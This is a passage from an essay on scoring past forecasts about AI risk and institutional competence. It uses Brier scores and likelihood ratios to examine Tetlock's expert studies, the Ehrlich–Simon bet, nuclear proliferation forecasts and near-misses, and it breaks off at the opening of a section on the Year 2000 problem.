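# Scoring past forecasts about AI and about the competence of institutions

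## How a forecast is scored, and why institutions are harder to score than technology

Most arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) contain two predictions. One is about how soon AI systems will reach some level of ability and how much harm they could then do. The other is about whether institutions, such as governments, companies, regulators and international bodies, will notice the danger in time and handle it well. A person can hold any combination of the two. Someone may expect very capable AI within a few years and trust governments to manage it, or expect it in fifty years and still think governments will manage it badly. To keep the predictions apart, it helps to call views of the technology "faster" or "slower" and to reserve "optimist" and "pessimist" for people who expect institutions to do well or badly.

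An estimate of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, can depend heavily on the prediction about institutions. Suppose two people both put the chance that someone builds dangerous AI this century at 80%. One thinks institutions would then have a 10% chance of failing to contain it, and the other thinks 90%. Their estimates of the total risk are 8% and 72%, even though they agree about the technology.

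Few people score predictions about the competence of institutions, partly because they are harder to check than predictions about technology. A forecast about technology can usually be checked against a test result, a price or a release date. There is no such measure for "Governments will not take this seriously until it is too late." The psychologist Philip Tetlock wrote in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), that policy disputes rest partly on counterfactual claims, about what would have happened had someone decided differently, and partly on moral claims that no observation could refute. One of his examples is Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" missile-defence programme. Admirers believe that it destabilised the Soviet Union and hastened the end of the Cold War, while detractors believe that it wasted billions and could have set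 off a ferocious escalation. The two sides can agree on every recorded fact and still disagree about what would have happened without Reagan, which nobody can observe.

Loose wording makes forecasts even harder to score, because a forecaster who uses it can hardly be wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on the context.

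### Scores, baselines and likelihood ratios

To be scored, a forecast must state what will happen, or how probable it is, before anyone knows the outcome. It also needs resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true.

The commonest measure for forecasts that carry a probability is the Brier score. Write the probability as a number p between 0 and 1, and write the outcome o as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for one forecast is (p − o)², and the score for a forecaster is the average over all of her forecasts. Lower is better. Zero means that she gave full confidence to the right answer every time, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 whatever happens. (Some tournaments use the original formula of 1950, which adds the squared error on "no" to the squared error on "yes" and so doubles these figures. It pays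 to check which version a source has used before comparing scores.)

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. If she announces p, her expected penalty is 0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p², which is smallest when p is 0.7. Her expected penalty is 0.21 if she announces 70% and 0.25 if she announces 90%. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if a forecaster does best under it by reporting her honest best guess, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) put it in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*.

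A score means little on its own, because some questions are easy. A forecaster should therefore beat a baseline, which is a simple rule such as "nothing changes" or "the trend continues", before anyone credits her with insight.

An imaginary aviation regulator must inspect every licensed airline by 31 December each year. It met the target in fifteen of the past twenty years. An optimist gives it an 80% chance in each of the next four years, and a pessimist gives it 30%. The regulator then meets the target in three years and misses it in one. The squared errors are as follows, with the past record of 75% as the baseline.

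| Year | Target | Optimist (80%) | Pessimist (30%) | Baseline (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | met | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | met | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | missed | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.5625 |
| 4 | met | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.0625 |
| Brier score | | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.1875 |

The optimist's general confidence in the regulator has scored much better than the pessimist's distrust, but slightly worse than a forecast of 75% every year based on the regulator's past record. The four years give no sign that she knows anything about the regulator that its record did not already show.

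The likelihood ratio determines how far a bystander should now move towards the optimist. It is how much more probable the results were under one view than under the other. If the years are independent, this run of results had a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.102, under the optimist's view, and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 0.019, under the pessimist's. The ratio is roughly 5.4. A bystander who began by thinking the pessimist twice as likely to be right should multiply odds of 1 to 2 by 5.4, which gives 2.7 to 1 in favour of the optimist, or a probability of about 73%.

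The same arithmetic shows when an outcome provides almost no evidence. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance to an AI catastrophe next year and another gives 0.1%. If no catastrophe happens, their squared errors are 0.0001 and 0.000001, both close to perfect, and the likelihood ratio between their views is 1.009. A pessimist who expects disaster from machines that do not exist yet predicts a quiet year almost as firmly as an optimist does, so a quiet year is almost no reason to favor either view. People often overlook this when they argue in public about who has been "proved right" on AI.

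### What a fair test of an institution needs

A workable definition of institutional competence is how well a named institution performs a stated task, compared with a stated alternative. "Regulators are hopeless" is too vague to score because it specifies neither an institution nor a task. "The aviation regulator will fail to inspect every licensed airline by 31 December" specifies both, along with the outcome measure. The measure has to be chosen before the event, because afterwards each side will choose one that suits it. An optimist about the regulator will count inspections, for example, while a pessimist will count crashes. Dan Gardner and Tetlock, in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), imagined a system in which advocates on either side of a policy dispute would state beforehand what results they expected, what evidence would settle the matter and under what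 conditions they would agree to say "I was wrong". They recognised that such a system needs an arbiter whom even the losers think fair.

The score also depends on what the institution is compared with. An inspection rate of 75% looks poor against a standard of 100% but might look excellent against the rate achieved by the regulator in a neighbouring country. Much disagreement over whether an institution "failed" is about which comparison to use, and people seldom say which one they have in mind.

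Many forecasts about institutions are conditional, such as "the regulator will meet its target if parliament pays for forty more inspectors". Nobody can score this forecast unless parliament paid for all forty. If it paid for only twenty, the forecaster could claim to be right if the regulator met the target, or say the condition wasn't met if the regulator missed it.

Even if the regulator does inspect every airline, its competence may not be the reason. It may have worked hard, or half the airlines may have gone bankrupt in the spring, leaving few to inspect. A fair test needs some way to attribute the result to the institution, and tests based on large events usually fail this requirement. In his first chapter, Tetlock set out what a convincing case against a decision maker would have to show: that the leaders misread the situation, that their misreading put everyone on a clearly worse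 path than one then open to them, and that they could have avoided the mistake by taking proper care over the information they had. He applied this standard to the charge that the Bush administration had ignored the threat from Al Qaeda in the summer of 2001. Classified memos had warned of an attack, but a fair judgment also had to consider how vague those warnings were and how loudly people would have protested if the FBI and the CIA had begun to coordinate before anything had happened.

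Finally, a sample of cases is informative only if whoever chose them didn't know the outcomes, or at least didn't choose by them. If people discuss a regulator only because a plane crashed, its failure is no surprise. A list of such cases will make every regulator look bad, while a list of averted disasters will make regulators look too good.

Very few real cases meet all of these demands, and even a well-made test may come too late to be useful. Karger and colleagues call this a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because the questions that matter most for existential risk may take decades to resolve, while those that resolve next year are only doubtfully connected to them. They propose two partial solutions. The first is to collect clusters of short-run indicators, each of which experts expect to correlate with the distant outcome but not much with the other indicators. The second is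 reciprocal scoring, in which proven forecasters are put into separate teams and each team predicts the other's median answer. The teams get feedback in days, but it is feedback about agreement, and Karger and colleagues grant that it isn't based on any objective truth. If all the good forecasters share a mistaken idea of how governments behave, each team will predict the other's mistake and score well.

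### Forecasts and warnings

A warning is a statement of what will happen unless someone acts. Journalists often report it as a forecast, but it can be tested only if no one acts. When people heed a warning and the disaster doesn't happen, the warning may have been correct or the danger may never have been serious, and we can't tell which from the outcome alone. The Year 2000 computer problem is a familiar example.

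Stefan Schubert argued that this confusion biases predictions toward disaster. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), he used the term "sleepwalk bias" for people's tendency to picture others sleepwalking into a disaster too often, when those others will work with determination and ingenuity to prevent it. His examples included Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert a revolution, and various forecasts that resources would run out.

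Schubert saw two causes of this bias. It is easier to extend a trend than to think through how people will respond to it, and speakers slide between forecasting and warning without noticing, perhaps to their own advantage. "There will probably be a disaster" alarms people much more than "there will be a disaster if nobody does anything", because everybody knows that someone will do something. The alarm may then prompt action that prevents the disaster, making the forecast self-defeating. If people who worry about existential risk share the bias, they are somewhat too pessimistic. Schubert offered this as one consideration that others might outweigh, and added that it would be dangerous to relax because of it, since a reassuring forecast can also defeat itself.

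Readers of the post questioned his evidence. One said that finding out whether the bias exists would require gathering a representative sample of predictions and warnings and checking how they turned out, which would be hard because examples come to mind on both sides. Others gave examples. The crisis that led to the First World War unfolded over more than a month, and an observer might well have expected diplomats to settle it. Fishing fleets emptied major fisheries. Another reader objected to treating Thomas Malthus as a failed prophet, arguing that Malthus had said food would run out if population grew without limit, a condition that was never met.

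The sampling objection seems right, and it weakens Schubert's argument. His examples are a few famous cases that ended well, and a critic could list a few that ended badly, but neither list can be used to estimate a rate. The worst outcomes are also missing from the record. Only survivors can compile a list of past warnings, so it will contain no extinctions, whatever the true risk was. Schubert's later refinement holds up best. Sleepwalking is more likely, he suggested, where people cannot observe the disaster in time or cannot do much about it once they see it, and most people distinguish too little between such cases and the rest. A forecaster can at least check a new case for these two conditions.

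Conditional forecasts can avoid the problem of self-defeating predictions. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay that builds on Schubert, recommends giving a separate probability for each possible response, such as one if governments regulate strictly and another if they do nothing. The essay also suggests that some of the huge spread in estimates of AI risk may come from people assuming different responses without saying so. That is plausible, and stating the assumed response takes little effort.

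A reader of the essay disputed the idea that an unconditional forecast must be wrong if publishing it changes the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that when experts publish a probability p of disaster, the true chance becomes 0.6 − 0.5p. If they publish 60%, people become alarmed and the true chance drops to 30%. If they publish zero, people relax and it is 60%. But if they publish 40%, the true chance is also 40%, so the forecast is accurate even with its own influence included. At least one such forecast exists whenever the true chance varies continuously with the published one. Forecasters might not be able to find it in practice, because they would need to know how strongly the world reacts to them.

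Conditional forecasts are hard to score fully because only one of the conditions can occur. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 5% with a treaty and 40% without one. If governments sign the treaty, the 5% forecast can be scored but the 40% forecast never can, so her claim that the treaty lowers the risk by 35 percentage points can't be scored either.

### Tetlock's experts and their excuses

*Expert Political Judgment* reports the best-known attempt to score political experts at scale. Over nearly twenty years, Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts (some 28,000, according to his essay with Gardner). The participants included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. According to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, they typically held a doctorate and had an average of twelve years' experience in their field. Tetlock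 had to promise them anonymity because professionals were wary of taking part.

The usual question had three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. For example, a government might keep, lose or strengthen its position at the next election, or economic growth might fall below 1.75%, rise above 3.25% or land in between. Tetlock then scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. An expert was well calibrated if things given a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time, and discriminated well if the things that happened had been given high probabilities and the things that did not had been given low ones. A person who always quotes the long-run average may be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing the cases where something will happen from those where it won't.

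The experts barely did better than assigning equal probability to each of the three outcomes. They did slightly worse than simple rules that projected the recent past forward, and formal statistical models beat everyone by a wide margin. Experts were no more accurate within their own specialism than experts from outside it. They clearly outperformed only one group, Berkeley undergraduates, a result that popular accounts of the book tend to omit.

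The better experts differed from the worse in their style of thinking. Tetlock used Isaiah Berlin's terms "hedgehogs" for experts who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and "foxes" for those who draw on many sources and readily say "however". The foxes scored higher on both measures and came closer to updating their beliefs as a likelihood ratio requires. When a result surprised them, foxes shifted their beliefs by about 59% of the amount their earlier statements implied, and hedgehogs by about 19%. In some exercises, the hedgehogs shifted their beliefs in the wrong direction.

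Collins reports an objection to these findings from the economist Bryan Caplan, that Tetlock asked hard questions with closely bounded answers, which makes the chimp's random guesses look better. The experts would have looked wiser if Tetlock had also asked whether an economy would grow by a million per cent next year. This is a fair point about the chimp, but it does little to explain why the experts lost to simple extrapolation, which was tested on the same questions.

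A more serious limit is that the experts were filling in a survey with nothing at stake, and Tetlock and colleagues later acknowledged that the design did not encourage anyone's best performance. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a tournament that did. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won it, and the top 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, did not fall back towards the average the following year. So some people can forecast well, but AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes questions that generally resolved in less than a year and that the organisers had picked so that a sensible answer lay between 10% and 90%. The tournament could not show whether the skill carries over to rare events decades away.

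The 2005 study's record of what experts said when they were wrong may be its most useful part for anyone comparing old forecasts with events. Some said the predicted event had nearly happened and only a small accident had prevented it. Some said only the timing was off and the event would still come. Others said they had made the right mistake, because it was better to overestimate the danger than to underestimate it. Tetlock heard the last two again in 2004 from supporters of the invasion of Iraq, who either asked for more patience in the search for Saddam Hussein's weapons or argued that overrating his arsenal had been the prudent error. Some hedgehogs also complained that the questions covered too short a period to reveal the deep trends they had identified, but they held opposite views of what those trends were, so most of them had to be wrong over the long run as well. Many experts also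 remembered giving higher probabilities to the actual outcomes than they had.

Any of these excuses can sometimes be true, since near misses do occur and timing is hard to predict. But the experts applied them selectively, often asking for credit for their own near misses, while, as Collins notes, almost none of them gave the same credit to rivals whose predictions had failed. Even when Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for the excuses, the hedgehogs still did worse. Both sides of a debate about institutions can use these excuses. A pessimist whose predicted disaster did not happen can say that everyone was lucky, and an optimist can explain a regulator's failure by saying that the reform was nearly in place.

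### The Ehrlich–Simon bet

A bet ought to make a forecast easier to score. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged anyone who thought the earth's resources were running out to name a raw material and a future date. He would bet that its price would fall by then. Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist and author of *The Population Bomb*, accepted together with John Holdren and John Harte. They chose equal dollar amounts of chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, over ten years. *Luck or Insight?*, published by HumanProgress, a site sympathetic to Simon, gives the stake as $1,000. By 1990 the basket's price had fallen so far after inflation that Ehrlich's side owed $576.07.

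The bet was an unambiguous test. The two parties had agreed on the items, the dates and the measure, so neither could claim afterwards that he had meant something else. Textbooks and newspaper columns presented Simon's win as proof that human ingenuity overcomes scarcity.

In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) replayed the bet from every possible starting year, using inflation-adjusted prices of the same five metals from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 ten-year periods, with an average return of 12.8%, and 59.5% of the 84 twenty-five-year periods. The decade of the actual bet was among the fifteen worst for Ehrlich's side.

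The periods in that count overlap heavily (1950–1960 and 1951–1961 share nine years), so the 99 periods hold about as much independent information as ten. In an earlier tally of the ten separate decades of the twentieth century, which Kiel and colleagues cite, Simon would have won five by large margins, and also the century as a whole. The newer series also stops in 2008, after a steep rise in commodity prices, and its last ten-year period is the best one for Ehrlich. It is safer to conclude that a ten-year bet on this basket was not far from a coin toss than that Ehrlich was right, and the result of one such bet is weak evidence for either man's view.

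Simon always admitted that he could lose his bet with Ehrlich, as Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* records, so even his view of the world did not make a fall in prices certain. Suppose his view gave a fall a probability of 70% and Ehrlich's gave it 35%. These figures are guesses, but with them the actual fall in prices has a likelihood ratio of 2, enough to move an undecided person from 50% to 67% confidence in Simon's view.

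The price of tin may also reflect more than scarcity. Kiel and colleagues list other things that move metal prices, including the business cycle, cartels, speculation and political upheaval in mining countries. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, went further and argued that prices reflect the relative scarcity of resources, not their absolute scarcity, so the wager could not have settled the dispute whoever won. If Lawn is right, Ehrlich and Simon had agreed on a precise way to settle a slightly different question from the one they were arguing about. Precise resolution criteria always carry this risk, and it is greater when the original disagreement is vague, as arguments about whether institutions are competent tend to be.

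The bet did not end the dispute between Simon and Ehrlich. *Care to Wager Again?* recounts that Simon refused a counter-offer from Ehrlich and a colleague in 1995, and the two sides never agreed on terms for a rematch. Donella Meadows compared their bet with a climate bet from the same period, which the pessimist won. James Hansen won $100 from a sceptic named Ellsaesser when 1990 was the warmest year on record by all three of the measures they were using. Ellsaesser paid and said, "I think he lucked out." Ehrlich's defenders would say the same of Simon, but in his case someone later checked how the bet would have turned out in other decades.

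## Forecasts that nuclear weapons would spread and be used

Forecasts about nuclear weapons test views of institutions more directly than a bet on the price of tin does, because the outcome depends on what governments decide. Since 1945, officials and scholars have made many forecasts about how many states would build the bomb and whether anyone would use it again. Most of these forecasters expected worse than what has happened so far.

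### What Kennedy and Snow predicted

At a news conference on 21 March 1963, a reporter asked John F. Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that, "unless we are successful", there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He then spoke of the possibility that a president in the 1970s would face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had the weapons. People who quote him often omit the condition, and some change the number. In *Predicting Proliferation*, a Brookings Institution history of such forecasts, Yusuf (2009) writes that Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 new nuclear states, but Kennedy was giving the total.

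By the end of 1970 five states had tested a nuclear weapon and a sixth, Israel, had probably built one. India became the seventh nuclear state with its first test in 1974. Today there are nine, still fewer than Kennedy feared for 1970: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist, was more definite. In a 1960 speech, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, he offered his audience a choice between two futures. In one, the powers agreed to stop testing and accepted some risk. In the other, they reached no agreement, the arms race accelerated, and China and several other states had a stock of bombs within six years at most. Snow said that "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off." He called this a certainty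 and said he was speaking as responsibly as he could.

Snow's forecast seems wrong, even though it too had a condition. No nuclear explosion has killed anyone in war since 1945. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which on a strict reading cancels his prediction. That reading seems too generous to him, since the three powers went on testing underground and their stockpiles kept growing. Snow reasoned that if enough states made enough bombs, some would explode through accident, folly or madness, and the treaty did little to limit the number of bombs. If he had been right about the odds, the 1960s should have been nearly as dangerous with the treaty as without it.

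Snow's wording is also ambiguous. He almost certainly meant nuclear explosions, but he set no resolution criteria that would exclude accidents in which only a bomb's conventional explosives detonated. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and the conventional explosives in some of the bombs detonated and scattered plutonium. A stubborn defender could cite these accidents as evidence that bombs had "gone off" within ten years.

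### Warnings that worked, or forecasts that were wrong?

Kennedy and Snow were arguing for a test ban, so their statements were warnings. Governments then signed the partial test ban and, in 1968, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The treaties may have prevented the outcome Kennedy feared, or he may have been wrong about what states would do.

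The dates suggest he was partly wrong. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force only in March 1970, so it can hardly explain why there were about six nuclear powers that year and not ten. The partial test ban came earlier, but it still allowed underground tests, and a state can build a simple bomb without testing it.

In a classified forecast in February 1963, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told Kennedy that at least eight more states might have the bomb within a decade. Yusuf lists them as China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China and Israel had it by February 1973, India and South Africa got it later, and the other four never did. West Germany and Japan had still not ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty when the decade ended.

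Yusuf attributes such errors to early forecasters looking at which states could build a bomb and paying too little attention to which ones wanted to. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation once it had the physical ability. He based that rule on a handful of cases, and it was already doubtful. In 1962 the British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox dated Canada's ability to build a bomb to 1957 and described the mood there as hostile to the idea. McNamara did rate motives in his memorandum, as high in China, moderate to high in Israel and low or unclear in most of the others. Keeping only the countries with a strong motive would have made his list shorter and more accurate, but he would have missed India and South Africa.

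Forecasters did not learn much from these misses. After China's first test in 1964, Beaton, who had been one of the optimists, predicted up to 32 nuclear states by 1995. Of the 24 new ones he named, only Pakistan and South Africa built a weapon. In 1975 the CIA listed ten states with the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives, and again only Pakistan and South Africa did.

Yusuf found that independent experts exaggerated the spread of nuclear weapons more than intelligence agencies did, and that every state which eventually built the bomb had appeared on at least one list of suspected proliferators. The second finding is less impressive because the lists ran to two dozen names. Forecasters also underestimated how quickly a state could build the bomb. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

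Institutions still deserve some credit. In 1960 American intelligence forecast that European allies able to build the bomb would hold back as long as they could rely on American protection. The condition held, and the allies did hold back, apart from France, which had already tested a bomb. The clearest evidence comes from states such as South Korea and Taiwan, both on the CIA's 1975 list, which began weapons programmes and then gave them up under American pressure.

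The treaty's contribution is harder to judge. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, South Africa joined after dismantling its bombs, and North Korea joined and then left. Almost every state that stayed in the treaty has kept its promise, but a government that wants the bomb has good reason to stay out, and one that doesn't gives up little by signing. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argued that American experts and policy makers shared a single view of the nuclear past and future, which he called the "proliferation paradigm". Anyone who believes that weapons naturally spread will credit policy whenever a state abstains, even if that state never wanted the bomb. Kennedy's numbers for 1970 look like a mistaken forecast. The treaties, alliances and American pressure probably explain part of the gap between forecasts and outcomes in later decades, but nobody has a good way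 to estimate how much.

### Forecasts scored after 25 years

A side project of Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts provides a better test than famous quotations, which are a poor sample of forecasts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both groups judged how likely 21 candidates were to declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists, defined as people who worked on the subject in question, with well-educated people who did not.

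The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better. The "base rate" column gives the score for always forecasting the true frequency of change for the period. That score is hard to beat because nobody could have known the frequency in advance.

| Question and horizon | Specialists | Generalists | Base rate | "No change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
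| New nuclear powers, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| New nuclear powers, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Over all three periods, the proliferation specialists averaged 0.03 and the generalists 0.06. On borders, the specialists averaged 0.10 and the generalists 0.09, a difference too small to mean anything. When the proliferation specialists gave a state more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. Over 25 years, both groups overestimated how far the bomb would spread, but only by about 4 and 6 percentage points, far less than Beaton had.

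One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested the following year, and North Korea tested in 2006. Yusuf's statement that virtually no one expected India's declaration is therefore a little too strong.

To explain why expertise helped forecasters with bombs but not with borders, Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the requirements for building a bomb follow from well-understood engineering, while political science has no comparable account of what makes a border move. They also think that four questions might reproduce most of the specialists' judgments: whether a state has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, whether allies or treaties could reassure it, and whether pressure or payment could make it stop. These questions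 are mostly about motive, which the forecasters of the early 1960s had neglected.

But the evidence is thin. Four specialists took part in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Only three states changed status (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and the researchers counted two of those twice because they had asked about them in both years. Tetlock and colleagues had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters a reasonable chance. Their results show that a specialist can sometimes forecast 25 years ahead on a suitable question, but not how often questions are suitable.

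### Near-misses as a test of safety

The spread of nuclear weapons leaves a public record of tests and declarations. It is harder to check whether the institutions that hold the weapons handle them safely, because no accident has ever started a nuclear war. The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to address this problem in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying near-accidents.

He compared two schools of thought about dangerous technology. The optimists studied "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where serious accidents are rare. They believed that an organisation can run a hazardous system safely for a very long time if its leaders put safety first, build in backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. The pessimists followed the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* appeared in 1984. Perrow argued that in some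 systems the parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Accidents in such a system are "normal" because they follow from its design. Backups may increase the risk by adding more parts that can interact.

Several decades without an accidental nuclear war fit both theories, because Perrow's followers also expect catastrophes to be rare. So Sagan asked what each theory implied about smaller events, and searched the history of American nuclear forces for them. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wrongly wired alarm sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights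 to stop them.

The Greenland crash of 1968 better illustrates Perrow's point about backups. The bomber was circling near the early-warning radar at Thule so that, if headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether it had been attacked or had broken down. If the bomber had crashed into the radar station, headquarters might have lost the radar and its backup together, which would have looked like an attack. Sagan concluded that the history fitted Perrow's theory better than the optimists'.

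An optimist can accept every one of these incidents and draw the opposite conclusion, because something or somebody kept each one from escalating. Two false alarms at the American air-defence headquarters can be read either way. In November 1979 a training tape caused screens to show a massive Soviet attack, and the air force responded by moving its testing to a separate site. Seven months later a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. An optimist would point out that the staff recognised both alarms as false and corrected the first fault, while a pessimist would reply that this correction did not prevent the second alarm.

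The same near-misses can support both pessimists and optimists. Suppose historians find 20 near-misses, and that a pessimist gave each a 10% chance of ending in a nuclear explosion while an optimist gave each 1%. The chance that all 20 would end harmlessly was 0.12 by the pessimist's estimate and 0.82 by the optimist's, so the outcomes favour the optimist by a likelihood ratio of nearly 7 to 1. But if the optimist had expected two or three near-misses and the pessimist about 20, the number of near-misses favours the pessimist, perhaps by much more. Which effect is larger depends on what each predicted beforehand, and hardly anyone records such predictions.

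People also disagree about what counts as a near-miss. In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked their forecasters how often the United States and the Soviet Union had come very close to nuclear war. Forecasters who thought deterrence was fragile counted many more near-misses than those who thought it was robust, with a correlation of 0.79 between the two beliefs. Their reading of history may have shaped their view of deterrence. But if their view of deterrence shaped their reading of history, a count of near-misses partly measures the opinions of whoever is counting.

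Near-misses are more informative when we know what stopped them. A near-miss supports the optimist if a safeguard worked as designed, but not if an officer had to improvise with his headlights. In *How Bad Would the Further Spread of Nuclear Weapons Be?*, Heisbourg makes the related argument that the long period without nuclear use has made the spread of weapons look more benign than it was.

### The arithmetic of a disaster that did not happen

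Leaving near-misses aside, the remaining evidence is that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since Nagasaki. If the probability of use is the same r every year, and the years are independent, the chance of 81 years without use is (1 − r)^81. The chance of at least one use in the next century is 1 − (1 − r)^100.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without use | Chance of use in the next 100 years |
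|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.016 | 99% |
| 1% | 0.44 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.92 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 1% |

The long period without nuclear use is strong evidence against a risk of 5% a year, and stronger still against Snow's certainty that bombs would go off within ten years. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between 1% and 0.1%. The likelihood ratio is 0.92 divided by 0.44, or about 2, so a person who began by thinking those two figures equally likely should now be about 68% confident in the lower one. The difference matters a great deal, because at 1% a year nuclear use in the next century is more likely than not, while at 0.1% the chance is about one in ten. It would take about 330 years without nuclear use to bring the ratio to 20.

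The assumption that the risk was constant is also doubtful. Much of the danger may have been concentrated in a few weeks, such as those of October 1962. If so, some of the years without nuclear use were years when there was little risk of it.

Tetlock and colleagues also asked the 1997 group about nuclear war. On average, the proliferation specialists gave an 11% chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within 25 years, and the generalists gave 18%. None was used by 2022, so the specialists got better Brier scores, as did forecasters who thought deterrence was robust. But the outcome favors the specialists' average over the generalists' by a likelihood ratio of only 0.89/0.82, or about 1.09. Had a nuclear war broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73, reversing the ranking. Tetlock and colleagues admit that nobody can tell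 whether the true yearly risk was 5% and the world was lucky, or whether the risk was a billion times smaller.

For catastrophes, they recommend replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic score, which takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The Brier score barely distinguishes between people who dismiss a disaster that then happens. Someone who gave it 1% scores 0.98, and someone who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998. The logarithmic score gives them 4.6 and 6.9. It penalizes complacency far more heavily, but only after the catastrophe, when there may be nobody left to calculate it.

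### How the two sides of the AI debate use the record

Supporters of a treaty on AI can cite Kennedy's remark as a warning that governments heeded, while people who think the warnings about AI are exaggerated can cite it as a failed prediction. Neither use is quite fair. His figure for 1970 was far too high even before the main treaty came into force, which weakens the first reading, and American pressure did much to limit the spread of weapons afterwards, which weakens the second.

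In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser asked whether the world's elites would handle AI well. One participant in the online discussion gave the long period without nuclear use as his first reason for optimism. He had expected far more than two bombs to be used, so he had raised his estimate of people's ability to avert disasters. That reasoning is sound, but the size of the change should depend on the risk he had expected. It should be large if he had thought the risk was 5% a year and small if he had thought it was 1%.

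His critics replied that almost destroying ourselves does not reflect well on us, and that after a nuclear war they might not have been alive to discuss it. The second point applies mainly to a war between the superpowers. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan, for example, would have left most of the world's people alive to record it, so the fact that none has happened is evidence.

Another critic observed that relatively junior people had prevented some of the disasters. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false and reported it as a malfunction. The critic thought it very unlikely that anything similar would protect people from a dangerous AI. The optimist answered that he was using the nuclear record as one comparison among several, and that AI needed separate analysis.

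## The Year 2000 computer problem and the record of false alarms

The Year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is closer to an experiment than the Cold War is, because every country faced the same fault on the same day and some did far more about it than others. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without its treaties to see how far nuclear weapons would have spread.

In the 1950s and 1960s computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored years as two digits, writing 98 for 1998. They expected companies and governments to replace these programs long before the shortcut caused problems, according to the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999). Many of the programs were still in use as 2000 approached. On 1 January 2000 they would read 00 as 1900, and a pension system that subtracted the year of birth from the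 current year would calculate the age of someone born in 1930 as minus 30.

In principle, the repair was simply to find every two-digit year and add "19" or "20" in front. The New York Review of Books explained beforehand that the laborious part was finding them all. People worried even more about the roughly 50 billion chips inside medical devices, factory controls and other machines, because nobody knew which ones depended on the date.

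### What people expected and what failed

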